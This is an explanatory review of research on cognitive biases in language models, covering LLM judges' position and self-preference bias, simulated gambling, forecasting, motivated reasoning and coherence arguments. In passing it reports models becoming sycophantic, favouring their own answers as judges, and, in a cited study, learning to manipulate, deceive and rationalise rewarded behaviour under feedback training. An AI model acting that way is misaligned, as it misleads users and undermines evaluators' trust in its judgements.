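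In one study, language models judged pairs of answers shown in both orders. The study measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins that went to the answer shown first. This bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen3 8B. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.083.

A low score does not mean that order is irrelevant. Let f₁ be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first-listed answer both times, and f₂ the share in which it picks the second-listed answer both times. Leaving ties aside,

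position bias = |f₁ − f₂| / 2.

If f₁ and f₂ are both 10%, the score is zero even though the order decides a fifth of the verdicts. The flip rate measures this effect as the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order. Its median was 9% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, and 17% on JudgeBench, which is harder. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies that found rates of 25% to 50%, so newer judges seem less affected by order, though the tests differ.

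The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041 in that study. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict changed with their order in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those cases and whichever came first in one.

The flip rate also depends on how the verdict is read. Some software takes the verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first token, without letting the judge write an answer. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 pairs on which the judge had not committed to a verdict at the first token. The flip rate was 89.7% when the verdict was read from that token and 47.5% when the judge wrote its answer first.

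Position seems to matter most when the judge can't tell which answer is better. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one of the two competing models was clearly stronger, and it won overall in all ten repetitions, whichever model's answers the judges saw first. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that stayed the same when the order changed were correct 60% to 69% of the time, while those that flipped were correct 47% to 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Developers can therefore run each comparison in both orders and count a flip as a tie. Repeating a comparison in the same order would not help, because a biased judge can be very consistent. Qwen3 8B had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges and also the most repeatable verdicts.

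*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes simulated trials in which models decided between two parties. When the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, eight of the judge models showed a significant position bias. Many individual decisions also changed in ways that a steady preference for one position could not explain.

Language models used as judges seem to have almost lost their earlier preference for longer answers. In all 21 of Norman and colleagues' judges, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011. These correlations are surprisingly small, because with 2,391 comparisons, even judges indifferent to length would typically show correlations of about 0.02 in either direction by chance. The calculation needs checking before anyone relies on it.

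Judges still tend to be lenient towards their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether answers met specific criteria, some of which a program could check. They calculated

self-preference = rate of passing its own failures / rate of passing unrelated models' failures.

A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly, so its ratio may come from two small error rates, such as 10% and 0.5%. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, which could change the ranking of leading models. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

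The ratio can't show whether a model favours an answer because it is its own or because it made the same mistake in answering and judging. A model that misreads a task can give a wrong answer and then approve it for the same reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates these causes by comparing each judge with models of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, this comparison removed nearly all the measured self-preference. On MMLU, however, 7 of 11 models still significantly favoured their own answers.

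A model's name alone seems to have little effect on how a judge scores its work. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) labelled cybersecurity plans with the judge's own name, and the average score did not change over 108 comparisons. But if a judge supplies rewards in training, a bias toward its own work does damage whatever its cause, because the next model will learn the mistakes that the judge makes itself and fails to penalise.

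### A user's biased remarks

Most people use models in conversation, where the users' own biases appear in what they write. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, simulated this with Malberg and colleagues' questions. A language model wrote remarks that each expressed one of nine biases, such as an optimistic comment about how quickly a project would finish. Eight older models then answered questions testing for each of the nine biases, either after a biased remark, after a neutral one, or with no earlier conversation.

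The neutral remark separates two effects:

total change = (neutral − none) + (biased − neutral).

The first bracket is the effect of having any conversation, and the second is the effect of the bias in the remark. For Llama 3.1 8B, the total was 0.086 − 0.035 = +0.051. The table gives the average absolute bias scores for four of the models.

| Model | No remark | Neutral remark | Biased remark |
|---|---|---|---|
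| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

Six of the eight models had higher scores after a biased remark than with no conversation, but most of the increase came from having a conversation at all. In five models, a biased remark produced significantly lower scores than a neutral one. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that the models learned in training to resist obvious bias. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, both effects were reversed.

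A user's remark that showed a particular bias, such as loss aversion, was also no more likely to induce that bias in the models than to induce any other. The planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take) was unusual in that biased remarks of every kind tended to strengthen it.

The apparent effect of conversation may be partly noise, since noise inflates absolute scores. Signed scores would show whether the models became more biased or only less consistent. The extra turn also includes the model's own reply, which could influence its later choice. The paper describes its scoring in two ways, once as a continuous scale from −1 to 1 and once as three fixed values.

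These small effects are compatible with the large ones in the medical consultations, where the insistent patient named a specific wrong answer and defended it for three rounds. The users here made only one remark that showed a way of thinking. A model can be sycophantic about a user's conclusion without adopting the reasoning behind it.

### Repeated bets on a slot machine

Testing how a model reacts to its own losses requires repeated choices. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), six models played a simulated slot machine. A win paid three times the stake and came 30% of the time, so each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average. Models started each game with $100 and could stop at any time. Each model played 50 games under each of 64 combinations of prompt and betting rule, for a total of 19,200 games.

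When every bet was $10, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate. Larger bets make bankruptcy more likely even without bad judgement, so another test compared fixed and free betting with the same maximum bet. Averaged over three models, free betting still raised the bankruptcy rate by 7 to 45 percentage points, depending on the maximum.

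Further tests on Llama suggest that the risk of bankruptcy comes from letting it choose a new stake after a loss. It went bankrupt in 2% of games with a fixed stake of $70, and in 5% when it chose one stake at the start and kept it. When it could choose a new stake every round, it played about 16 rounds and went bankrupt in 85% of games. The rules may account for part of this difference, since a player who loses $70 has only $30 left and can't place the same bet again, while a player who can choose a smaller stake can continue.

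Lee and colleagues also measured loss chasing by the share of its remaining money that a model bets. This share rises after a loss even if the stake stays the same. A $10 bet is 10% of $100, but after a loss it is 11% of $90. With fixed bets, the share rose by 10% on average after a single loss, about as much as in this example. When the models could choose the stake, the share rose by 58%, so they were choosing to take more risk.

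In a separate investment game, asking models to set their own goals raised the bankruptcy rate from 19% to 36%. The models often raised their goals during play, so the goals did not work as stopping points.

"Gambling addiction" does not fairly describe this behaviour. Clinicians diagnose a gambling disorder from a persistent pattern that causes distress or harm, but each game began afresh and the model had nothing to lose. The researchers now say that "addiction-like" refers only to behaviour and does not imply craving or withdrawal. An earlier description of the study, quoted by the news site ReadWrite, made the stronger claim that models "internalize human-like cognitive biases" beyond imitating their training data.

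The behaviour is still a mistake when the prompt states the odds, because not playing has the best average result. But a model asked to play a slot machine may assume that playing is the task. An explicit instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed betting, as one would expect if an unclear objective was part of the problem.

Steering worked better here than in *CogBias*. In two open models, the researchers found a direction that separated bold bets from cautious ones. Moving the activations along it changed how much the models bet by more than moving them along random directions did. This shows that the models represent something that influences the size of their bets, but it doesn't show that this is a compulsion.

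For companies that let models trade or spend money, the practical risk is that a series of modest decisions will together use up the budget. However, the six models were small or are now old, and nobody has shown that current models would behave the same way with real money.

### Forecasts scored against real events

The evidence from forecasting is more favourable. In 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a website where people give probabilities for future events, and the Cup ranks entrants by how accurate their probabilities are.

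This result avoids two problems with the psychology tests. The system can't have memorised the answers, because the events had not happened yet, and nobody has to decide which answer counts as rational. A forecaster that often ignored base rates would also pay heavily for it. Under the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected penalty is

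q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is unavoidable uncertainty, and the second is the penalty for the forecaster's error. Someone who says 85% when the true probability is 9%, like many of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists, adds 0.58 to an unavoidable penalty of 0.08.

Smaller biases are much harder to detect. Suppose the true probability is 70% and the wording of the question moves the forecast to 76%. This adds 0.0036 to the expected penalty, which would be 0.21 even for a forecast of 70%. Even if every question were like this one, reliably distinguishing the biased forecaster from an unbiased one would take more than 900 questions. Winning a tournament therefore shows that a system's errors were small enough to beat the other entrants, but not that irrelevant details had no effect on its forecasts.

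Combining a model's answers can also hide its biases. A forecasting system can run a model many times and submit the average. This makes its forecasts less erratic, but Hägele and colleagues found that it did not reduce bias in o4-mini. The system could then forecast more accurately than people who are less biased but more erratic.

Averaging a model's answers to different wordings of a question can remove a bias from the final forecast while leaving it in the model. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and, when asked separately, a 56% chance that it won't. The second answer implies a 44% chance that it will, so the average is 52%. That may be a very good forecast, but a user who asks only one of the questions will get 60% or 44%, depending on the wording.

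Developers can use such averages to make a biased model reliable for forecasting, and for many purposes the quality of the whole system is what matters. But the method works only with quantities that can be averaged. The tournament also scores only beliefs, so its results do not show whether framing affects the same system's choices.

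## Motivated reasoning in people and in models

Researchers seldom argue about whether a particular bias would persist in AGI, but they have done so for motivated reasoning. The argument depends on what causes the bias in people. A language model might be largely free of it if people reason towards welcome conclusions because of pride and shame, but a far more capable system could have it too if the cause is that learners repeat whatever thoughts were rewarded.

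In 1990, the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished two kinds of goal. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer, for instance that their own project is going well. Directional goals produce motivated reasoning. Confirmation bias overlaps with motivated reasoning but doesn't require wanting a particular answer. A doctor who suspects cancer, but doesn't hope to find it, may still think of signs that fit more easily than signs that don't.

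### Why people believe what suits them

Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases as a neuroscientist, traces motivated reasoning to the way the brain chooses actions. The brain learns from experience which actions tend to bring reward. In the comments on *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Herd argues that this system also came to select "internal actions", roughly choices of what to think about next. Learning which thoughts lead to reward is much harder than learning which movements do, so the brain makes many mistakes. A thought that seems likely to end in "I was wrong" feels slightly unpleasant, and attention moves elsewhere.

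Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI built like a brain might work, gives a similar account in the same discussion. He thinks people plan by searching for thoughts that seem good, and that this search eventually finds the strategy of not thinking about unpleasant possibilities. Anxiety partly counteracts this by forcing attention back to the problem, as do customs such as appointing someone to find fault with a plan. Byrnes thinks this kind of planning produces the bias by default, so the bias needs no special explanation.

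Small distortions of attention can produce large errors. Suppose a project shows ten good signs, each of which should double the odds of success, and ten bad signs, each of which should halve them. Together they leave the odds even. A manager who looks at eight good signs and only four bad ones will put the odds at 2⁸ / 2⁴, or 16 to 1 in favour. The manager weighed each of those signs correctly but looked at too few of the bad ones. Herd thinks this makes the bias hard to correct afterwards. Knowing that you want the project to succeed doesn't tell you how many bad signs you missed, so you have to go back and look for them.

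In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains the bias through reinforcement learning. Someone who visits lion country and gets mauled should learn not to go back. But if the brain also learned to see through reward and punishment, the fright of noticing a lion would teach it to stop noticing lions. Alexander infers that reward shapes the parts of the brain that choose behaviour and has little effect on perception. Checking whether your taxes are overdue falls between the two, because opening the budgeting program is a behaviour meant to find something out. He suggests that motivated reasoning happens when the parts of the brain that learn from reward help to form beliefs.

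Alexander collected several readers' objections in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. One was that a system that maximises its total reward should want to see the lion, since being eaten is far worse than being frightened. One reader added that people who leave tax letters unopened may simply dislike opening them. Suppose a letter has a 10% chance of containing a demand that costs $100 if you answer it now and $1,000 if you ignore it. Opening it saves $90 on average. Someone who would pay more than $90 to avoid the dread of reading it will leave it closed, even if they judge the odds accurately.

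Alexander answers with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but never sells. A green arrow feels good and a red one feels bad, and the investor never suffers later for misreading the arrow. Yet investors don't start seeing red arrows as green, so fear of the consequences can't explain why their vision stays accurate. He allows that vision might still learn from reward, but only through general principles that can't make an exception for a single arrow.

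Another reader, who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, expressed the idea as a formula for how strongly a thought attracts attention:

salience = probability of being right × value if right.

By this formula, a 20% chance that a project will make someone's career can hold their attention better than an 80% chance that it will be a mild disappointment. On abstract questions, people rarely get clear feedback about the probability, so the value mostly determines what holds their attention. This may be why motivated reasoning is more common when people think about politics than when they decide whether to cross the road.

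Other explanations are evolutionary. One is that people argue more convincingly for what they sincerely believe, so they benefit from believing what serves their interests. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* rejects this as the main cause, since people also deceive themselves when there is nobody to persuade. For example, someone playing a computer game at 10 pm can decide that going to bed half an hour late isn't so bad. The post suggests that an old, short-sighted planner in the brain misleads a newer one that looks further ahead, and that evolution has not had time to fix the conflict. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't easily explain gamblers who overrate their next lottery ticket, unless the belief is itself pleasurable.

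If motivated reasoning is a leftover from recent human evolution, engineers have no reason to reproduce it. If it evolved for persuasion, an AI system might acquire it if training rewards persuading people. Byrnes's account gives the most reason to expect it in AGI, because any system that chooses its thoughts by their expected value would be at risk. All of this comes from informal posts and comments, though, and nobody in them offers an experiment that has decided between the explanations.

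### What training might reproduce

Byrnes considers an AI that designs a device and then looks for ways it could fail. The thought "the device will fail" should count against a plan while the AI is planning, but it is useful and deserves more attention when the AI is looking for faults. If the AI has one learned sense of which thoughts are good for both tasks, it will tend to avoid the thoughts that would reveal the faults.

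Engineers might give an AI separate standards for planning and for finding faults. Byrnes guesses, without much confidence, that this would not work, because real design work mixes the two and they compete for time. He expects a capable AI could instead learn habits of looking for what might go wrong, as careful people do. He thinks these habits would be good enough, though not perfect.

Alexander's example concerns an AI modelled on the brain, but his distinction also fits the training of language models fairly well. Pretraining resembles perception in his account, because its reward doesn't depend on whether the text is good news for anyone. Reinforcement learning shapes behaviour, including the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and a reasoning model's beliefs about a question depend partly on that reasoning. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User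 Feedback* (2024) found that reinforcement learning can lead a model to rationalise the rewarded behaviour in its written reasoning.

The effect should depend on what the system is rewarded for. One of Alexander's readers asked how AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft, overcame the fear of checking the hidden parts of the map. It probably had no such fear, because its reward came mainly from winning, and seeing an enemy army carried no penalty of its own. A player who avoided looking would have lost more games. The danger is greater when a system loses reward for reaching an unwelcome conclusion, such as that its plan has failed or that the user is mistaken.

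### Herd and his questioner

In late 2024, a participant in a LessWrong discussion asked Herd whether an agent based on a language model, able to work alone for months, could be immune to motivated reasoning. Herd replied that such agents would probably have some of it, but less than people. He thought they would lack the pride, competitiveness and shame that drive it in people, but would keep "echoes" of it because they learn from text by people who reason this way. He also expected some confirmation bias, because human writing links a belief more strongly to evidence for it than to evidence against it.

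Herd proposed a scripted review to reduce the remaining bias. Before the agent acts on an important conclusion, a separate call to the same model or another one would judge whether the decision matters enough to justify a lot more computation. If it does, the script would make the agent search for evidence and arguments against its conclusion. Herd warned that the review could overcompensate, since nobody would know how biased the agent was in a given case.

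His questioner asked why this would work better than a note on someone's desk telling them to spend ten minutes on the contrary evidence. Herd answered that people have to care enough to make it a habit, and often they don't, because agreeing with friends and family serves them better than being right. A programmer can make the check compulsory for a model. That is an advantage, but the same tendencies that favoured the conclusion could still lead the model to find only weak objections.

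The questioner then argued that developers would presumably train the whole system, including the review. If so, training should produce something like the review in the model anyway if it improves performance, and would push against it if it lowers the score. Herd doubted that developers would train the whole system, because training on long tasks is expensive. He expected them to train the model's reasoning but write the outer steps by hand. He also thought that a review used only when accuracy mattered would do little harm to performance.

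#### Does a model need feelings to be motivated?

Herd's claim about pride and shame fits poorly with his own theory, in which a learned prediction of reward directs attention and feelings matter because they supply the reward. Training can supply reward without feelings. Herd recognised this in the same exchange, where he said that human feedback biases a model towards what the training process "wants" and compared the resulting sycophancy to motivated reasoning. His argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that models have less reason than people to defend their reputations. They may still reason towards conclusions that earned approval in training.

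*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible counterexample to the idea that models lack motives. Models were more likely to choose tasks they rated as more motivating, and their ratings correlated strongly with effort and performance. The study concludes that models behave as if they have motivation. But preferring a task is different from believing something because one wants it to be true. Models could also give higher ratings to tasks they do well, which would explain some of the correlation even if they had no motivation.

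#### Would training find the useful checks?

The first half of the questioner's dilemma depends on training rewarding whatever is useful in practice. This assumption is reasonable for mathematics, where a one-sided search for evidence leads to wrong answers and lost reward, but less reasonable for rare, expensive errors. Suppose a review prevents one failure in every 1,000 tasks, and training deducts one point for a failure and 0.002 points for the review's extra computation. The review then gains an average of 0.001 points per task but loses 0.002, so training discourages it. If each failure would cost a company $100,000 in real use, the same review saves an average of $100 per task, so it can be well worth adding by hand even though training would never have produced it.

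The second half is strongest when approval determines the reward. If raters prefer a confident recommendation to one that gives serious objections, training the whole system will teach the model to raise weak objections and dismiss them. The script would still run every time, but it would have little effect. Keeping the review out of training would reduce this pressure, as Herd suggests, though the model doing the review will still have learned from human approval elsewhere.

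Neither argument shows that the bias must vanish or persist, but they suggest that a trained system would be most at risk on questions where nobody can check the answer and one conclusion is more welcome than another. Political questions often fit that description, and most of the direct experiments use them.

### Political opinions without a persona

Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political studies on ten models to test whether the human pattern appears when a model has no assigned identity (*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*). They use "base LLMs" to mean models without a persona, not models that have only been pretrained. The original studies gave their 8,558 human participants different information to change their goals.

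In one study, people read about an American energy law from 2007. Some learned where party leaders stood and expected to have to justify their party affiliation, which encouraged a directional goal. Their views were closer to their party's position than those of a control group. Others expected to have to justify their opinion of the law, which encouraged accuracy, and their views did not differ from the control group's. The other studies covered fracking and carbon nanotubes, oil drilling and immigration, and tax cuts and education, and varied factors such as how polarised the parties were.

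Pate and colleagues compared each model's average answers with people's across all the conditions of a study, using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties,

τ = (pairs of conditions in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The correlation is 1 if the model and the people rank the conditions identically, and around 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The highest value was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, so about 76% of pairs of conditions were in the same order in both rankings. Of the 22 correlations that could be calculated, only three were significantly positive, and five were below zero. Asking some of the models to explain their answers did not restore the human pattern.

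Another 18 correlations were missing because the models declined to answer too often. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave too few answers in every study, and only three models gave enough in all four. In the energy study, the motivational cue changed how often three of the models answered, so a cue can affect a model in a way that its average opinion doesn't show.

The results are good evidence that these models are poor substitutes for people in opinion surveys, but weaker evidence that models are free of motivated reasoning. People may move towards their party's position, but a model without a persona has not been given a party. Where the original results differed by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democratic respondents, because most models lean left. But giving a left-leaning answer is not the same as wanting to agree with Democratic leaders. A fairer test would use a conclusion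 that training had given the model some reason to favour.

The models did not reason like ideal accuracy seekers either. In two of the studies, human participants rated the arguments for and against a policy, and their support tended to follow those ratings (τ = 0.79 and 0.90). For the models, τ ranged from 0.19 to 0.77. Some of this gap may be noise, because the human averages come from more answers. Still, a model is not simply following the arguments if it rates those for a policy as stronger but does not support the policy more.

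### Partisan personas

Models show clearer signs of motivated reasoning when they are given a persona. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash, Reymond and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with eight personas covering four political and social attributes. In one task, personas made the models up to 9% worse at telling true news headlines from false ones.

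In the other task, they had to interpret numerical evidence, including evidence about gun control. Suppose, for example, that crime fell in 200 cities that banned handguns and rose in 100, while it fell in 90 cities without a ban and rose in 10. The ban looks successful at first because 200 is the largest number, but crime fell in only 67% of the cities with a ban, compared with 90% of those without one. A supporter of gun control may accept that first impression, while an opponent has a reason to work out the percentages.

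Models given political personas were up to 90% more likely to evaluate the gun-control evidence correctly when the right answer suited their persona's politics. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 40% to 76%, for example. Both headline figures are the largest effects found, and the typical effect would be smaller. Prompts designed to remove the bias were largely ineffective.

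Dash and colleagues' evidence tasks have correct answers, so a model that gets them wrong under a partisan persona is making an error, not just expressing a different opinion. But the model may be playing a character who would make that error, as when models are told to answer like a human participant. To test this, researchers could ask the model to drop the persona and evaluate the same evidence again. If it then answered correctly, the persona would have changed its performance but not its ability.

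Pate and colleagues also tried personas, using demographic details from the fracking and nanotube study, and still did not find the human pattern. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Pate and colleagues compared the models' average opinions with people's, whereas Dash and colleagues compared how well a persona handled congenial and uncongenial evidence. The second comparison is closer to what motivated reasoning means. It also matters in practice because a company might tell a model to act as its lawyer or salesperson and then rely on it to judge how strong the company's case is.

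### GPT-4o's opinion of its own essay

A model can also acquire a position to defend during a conversation. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* describes an experiment by the psychologists Mahzarin Banaji and Steven Lehr, who asked GPT-4o to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then to rate him. In one version they told it which essay to write. In the other they said it could choose, but that one kind would help them more.

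People in experiments like this tend to shift their attitudes towards what they have written, especially if they feel they chose to write it. The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. GPT-4o's ratings also moved towards its essay, and they moved much further when it was free to choose which essay to write. After choosing to write a favourable essay, it rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher than after choosing an unfavourable one, and his effect on Russia two points higher. Essays about Xi Jinping and Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, gave the same result.

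Some shift is unsurprising in a program that predicts text, because praise tends to follow praise. Lehr accepts this but argues that it can't explain why choice made the effect so much larger. But prediction could explain that too. Suppose half of all writers admire Putin. If an experimenter assigns the essays at random, half of the favourable ones will come from admirers. If writers choose for themselves, and 90% of admirers but only 30% of critics praise him, then 75% of the favourable essays will come from admirers. A model that continues the text as its writer would should therefore rate Putin higher after a favourable essay that was freely chosen than after one that was assigned.

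In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed a similar explanation for people, arguing that they partly infer their attitudes from their own behavior and that a free choice tells them more than a forced one. This inference requires no discomfort, and so no motive. A model that worked this way would still be biased by an ordinary standard, since a user who wants an assessment of Putin gains nothing from one that depends on which essay the model has just written.

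To separate these explanations, researchers could show the model a favourable essay that it didn't write and say that another author had freely chosen to write it. If the model's rating of Putin rose just as much, defending its own choice would not be the cause. If the rating rose only when the model believed the essay was its own, that would fit either Bem's explanation or dissonance.

Writing the essay did not alter GPT-4o's network, so the shift need not last beyond the conversation. But an agent that works for months may keep notes. If it recommends a supplier and records its reasons, it will reread them each time it returns to the decision, which could make it more favourable to that supplier. Newer models were reluctant to continue projects after past spending, which suggests that this need not happen, but those tests described an earlier decision and did not have the model make one.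 Herd suggests using a separate copy of the model for the review, which would help as long as the copy sees the evidence before the recommendation.

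## Theoretical arguments about more capable systems

People argued about how rational future machines would be long before anyone could test a language model for anchoring. Some of their arguments imply that capable systems will lose their biases, and others imply that biases will persist wherever thinking uses limited time or computing power. The cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths makes a further argument, which implies that machines will make systematic errors that differ from human ones.

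### A drive to become rational

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to make themselves more rational. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

The argument assumes a system that chooses whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, which can include changing its own software. A better algorithm improves everything the system does afterwards, so the change is very valuable whether the goal is curing a disease or winning at chess. The system will therefore look for flaws in itself, including irrationality, which wastes resources. Omohundro (2013) notes in *Rational agents have universal drives* that most goals require resources and that having more of them usually allows better outcomes.

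Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his 2008 talk, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using time and energy without ever being better off by their own standards.

Competition reduces some irrationality. Traders profit from other people's mistakes, and natural selection works in a similar way. But Omohundro points out that competition corrects only the errors somebody is currently exploiting. He thinks a self-improving AI would look for every possible vulnerability, including ones nobody had yet found, and remove them all unless this took too many resources. It would therefore come closer and closer to maximising expected utility.

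*AI prediction case study 5* objects that the theorem behind this argument shows only that an agent that departs from expected utility will lose assets for nothing in certain circumstances. The theorem doesn't show that those circumstances will arise or that the agent would respond by changing itself, so it doesn't show that an AI will be driven to become rational.

The argument also depends on the system inspecting and rewriting itself. Ordinary training is more like Omohundro's market, because it corrects errors that lower the reward and leaves the rest alone. If a model recommends 40% of a budget without an anchor and 60% with one, and the trainers never compare the two answers, the anchoring doesn't lower its reward. Even a system that did examine itself would have to rely on its existing judgement. Horter and colleagues' correction worked well for biases that the judging model could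 recognise and hardly at all for those it couldn't, and self-examination might fail in the same way.

### Money pumps

Inconsistent preferences can cost an agent money even if every choice looks reasonable to it at the time. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 units of money.

| Swap | Agent now has | Money left |
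|---|---|---|
| None | A | 10 |
| A for C | C | 9 |
| C for B | B | 8 |
| B for A | A | 7 |

The agent wanted every swap but is back where it began, 3 units poorer. Somebody could repeat the offers until the agent's money ran out, which is why philosophers call this a money pump. In Johan Gustafsson's version, from *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an academic pays a corrupt dean $20 for each swap of job contracts and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer.

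A rule that looks sensible can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose job A pays $100,000, job B pays $104,000 and job C pays $108,000, while A is the most prestigious and C the least. Someone who takes the more prestigious job unless the other pays over $5,000 more will prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an agent that avoids all dominated strategies will act as if it had consistent probabilities and maximised expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is strictly better. For example, an agent that pays to trade in a circle, ending with the option it started with, could have kept both that option and its money.

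Several familiar biases can be exploited in this way. In the disease problem, an agent that chose as most people do under both wordings could pay 1 unit to switch to the gamble after hearing how many people would die, then another unit to switch back after hearing how many would live.

The extra value people put on certainty is slightly harder to exploit. Yudkowsky uses a version of the Allais paradox in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Like the choices between $30 and $45, these preferences conflict with expected utility theory, because the second pair of gambles is the first with the probabilities halved.

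Yudkowsky illustrates how to exploit this with a switch set to A and a coin that will land in one minute. If the coin comes up heads, you win nothing. If it comes up tails, you get $1 million with the switch at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million with it at B. Before the coin lands, A gives you a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. The coin comes up tails. A would now give you a certain $1 million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back.

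Yudkowsky accepts that people can value the feeling of certainty, but doubts that a minute of comfort is worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million. An AI that had no such feelings couldn't justify the choice this way.

#### Bets against inconsistent beliefs

Inconsistent probabilities can lead to a similar loss. In an example from Yudkowsky, someone gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. They are offered a bet in which they give up one apple and get back 0.8 apples whether the coin lands heads or tails. By their own probabilities, the bet is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept it and are certain to lose a fifth of an apple. Most of the models in *OptimismBench* also had probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

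Base-rate neglect can also guarantee a loss. Take Gigerenzer's screening question, where 9.81% of women test positive and 0.9% both test positive and have cancer. Suppose a doctor accepts those figures but still puts the chance of cancer after a positive test at 85%. Adapting another of Yudkowsky's examples, a bookmaker could offer three bets on a woman who is about to take the test, each at a price the doctor thinks fair:

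1. The doctor pays $8.34 for a ticket worth $85 if the test is positive.
2. The doctor pays $85 for a ticket worth $100 if the woman has cancer, and gets the $85 back if the test is negative.
3. The bookmaker pays the doctor $0.90 for a ticket worth $100 if the test is positive and the woman has cancer.

The doctor loses $7.44 whatever happens. If the test is negative, the doctor has lost $8.34 and gained $0.90. If it is positive, the first ticket pays back the $85 spent on the second, and any $100 the doctor wins on the second goes to the bookmaker, who holds the third.

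But consistent beliefs can still be inaccurate. A doctor who wrongly believed that 36% of women in the region had breast cancer would also arrive at 85%, this time by applying Bayes' rule correctly. No bookmaker could guarantee a profit from that doctor, though one who knew the true rate would win on average. Pressure towards consistency could therefore make an AI's beliefs agree with one another while leaving some of them badly wrong.

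In practice, nobody offers doctors or chatbots these bets. If a system wrongly tells a patient that she almost certainly has cancer, the mistake harms her, but the system loses nothing unless its developers penalise the error. An agent could also easily protect its money without making its preferences consistent, by refusing to trade again once it notices that it has returned to its starting point.

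Yudkowsky says that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. He argues that people may not notice the inconsistencies left in a very capable machine, and so can reasonably treat it as consistent. On this view, the biases in psychology textbooks would disappear because they are simple enough for people to spot. The argument gives much less reason to expect subtler biases to disappear.

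### Preferences with gaps

The first premise of the general argument is that theorems show an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) examines the theorems people cite for this premise and denies that any theorem proves it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, but it is not about exploitation. Arguments from guaranteed betting losses are about exploitation, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem does rule out dominated strategies, but it assumes two of the four conditions.

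Thornley questions the completeness condition, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, they would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it. If the dollar makes no difference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

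A gap can lead to a loss. Someone who holds the egg and a dollar might swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing the dollar. But their preferences didn't require either swap, whereas the agent with cyclic preferences wanted to make every trade. They can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down, so they would refuse the egg alone after giving up the egg and the dollar. Thornley shows that an agent following this policy never has to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades.

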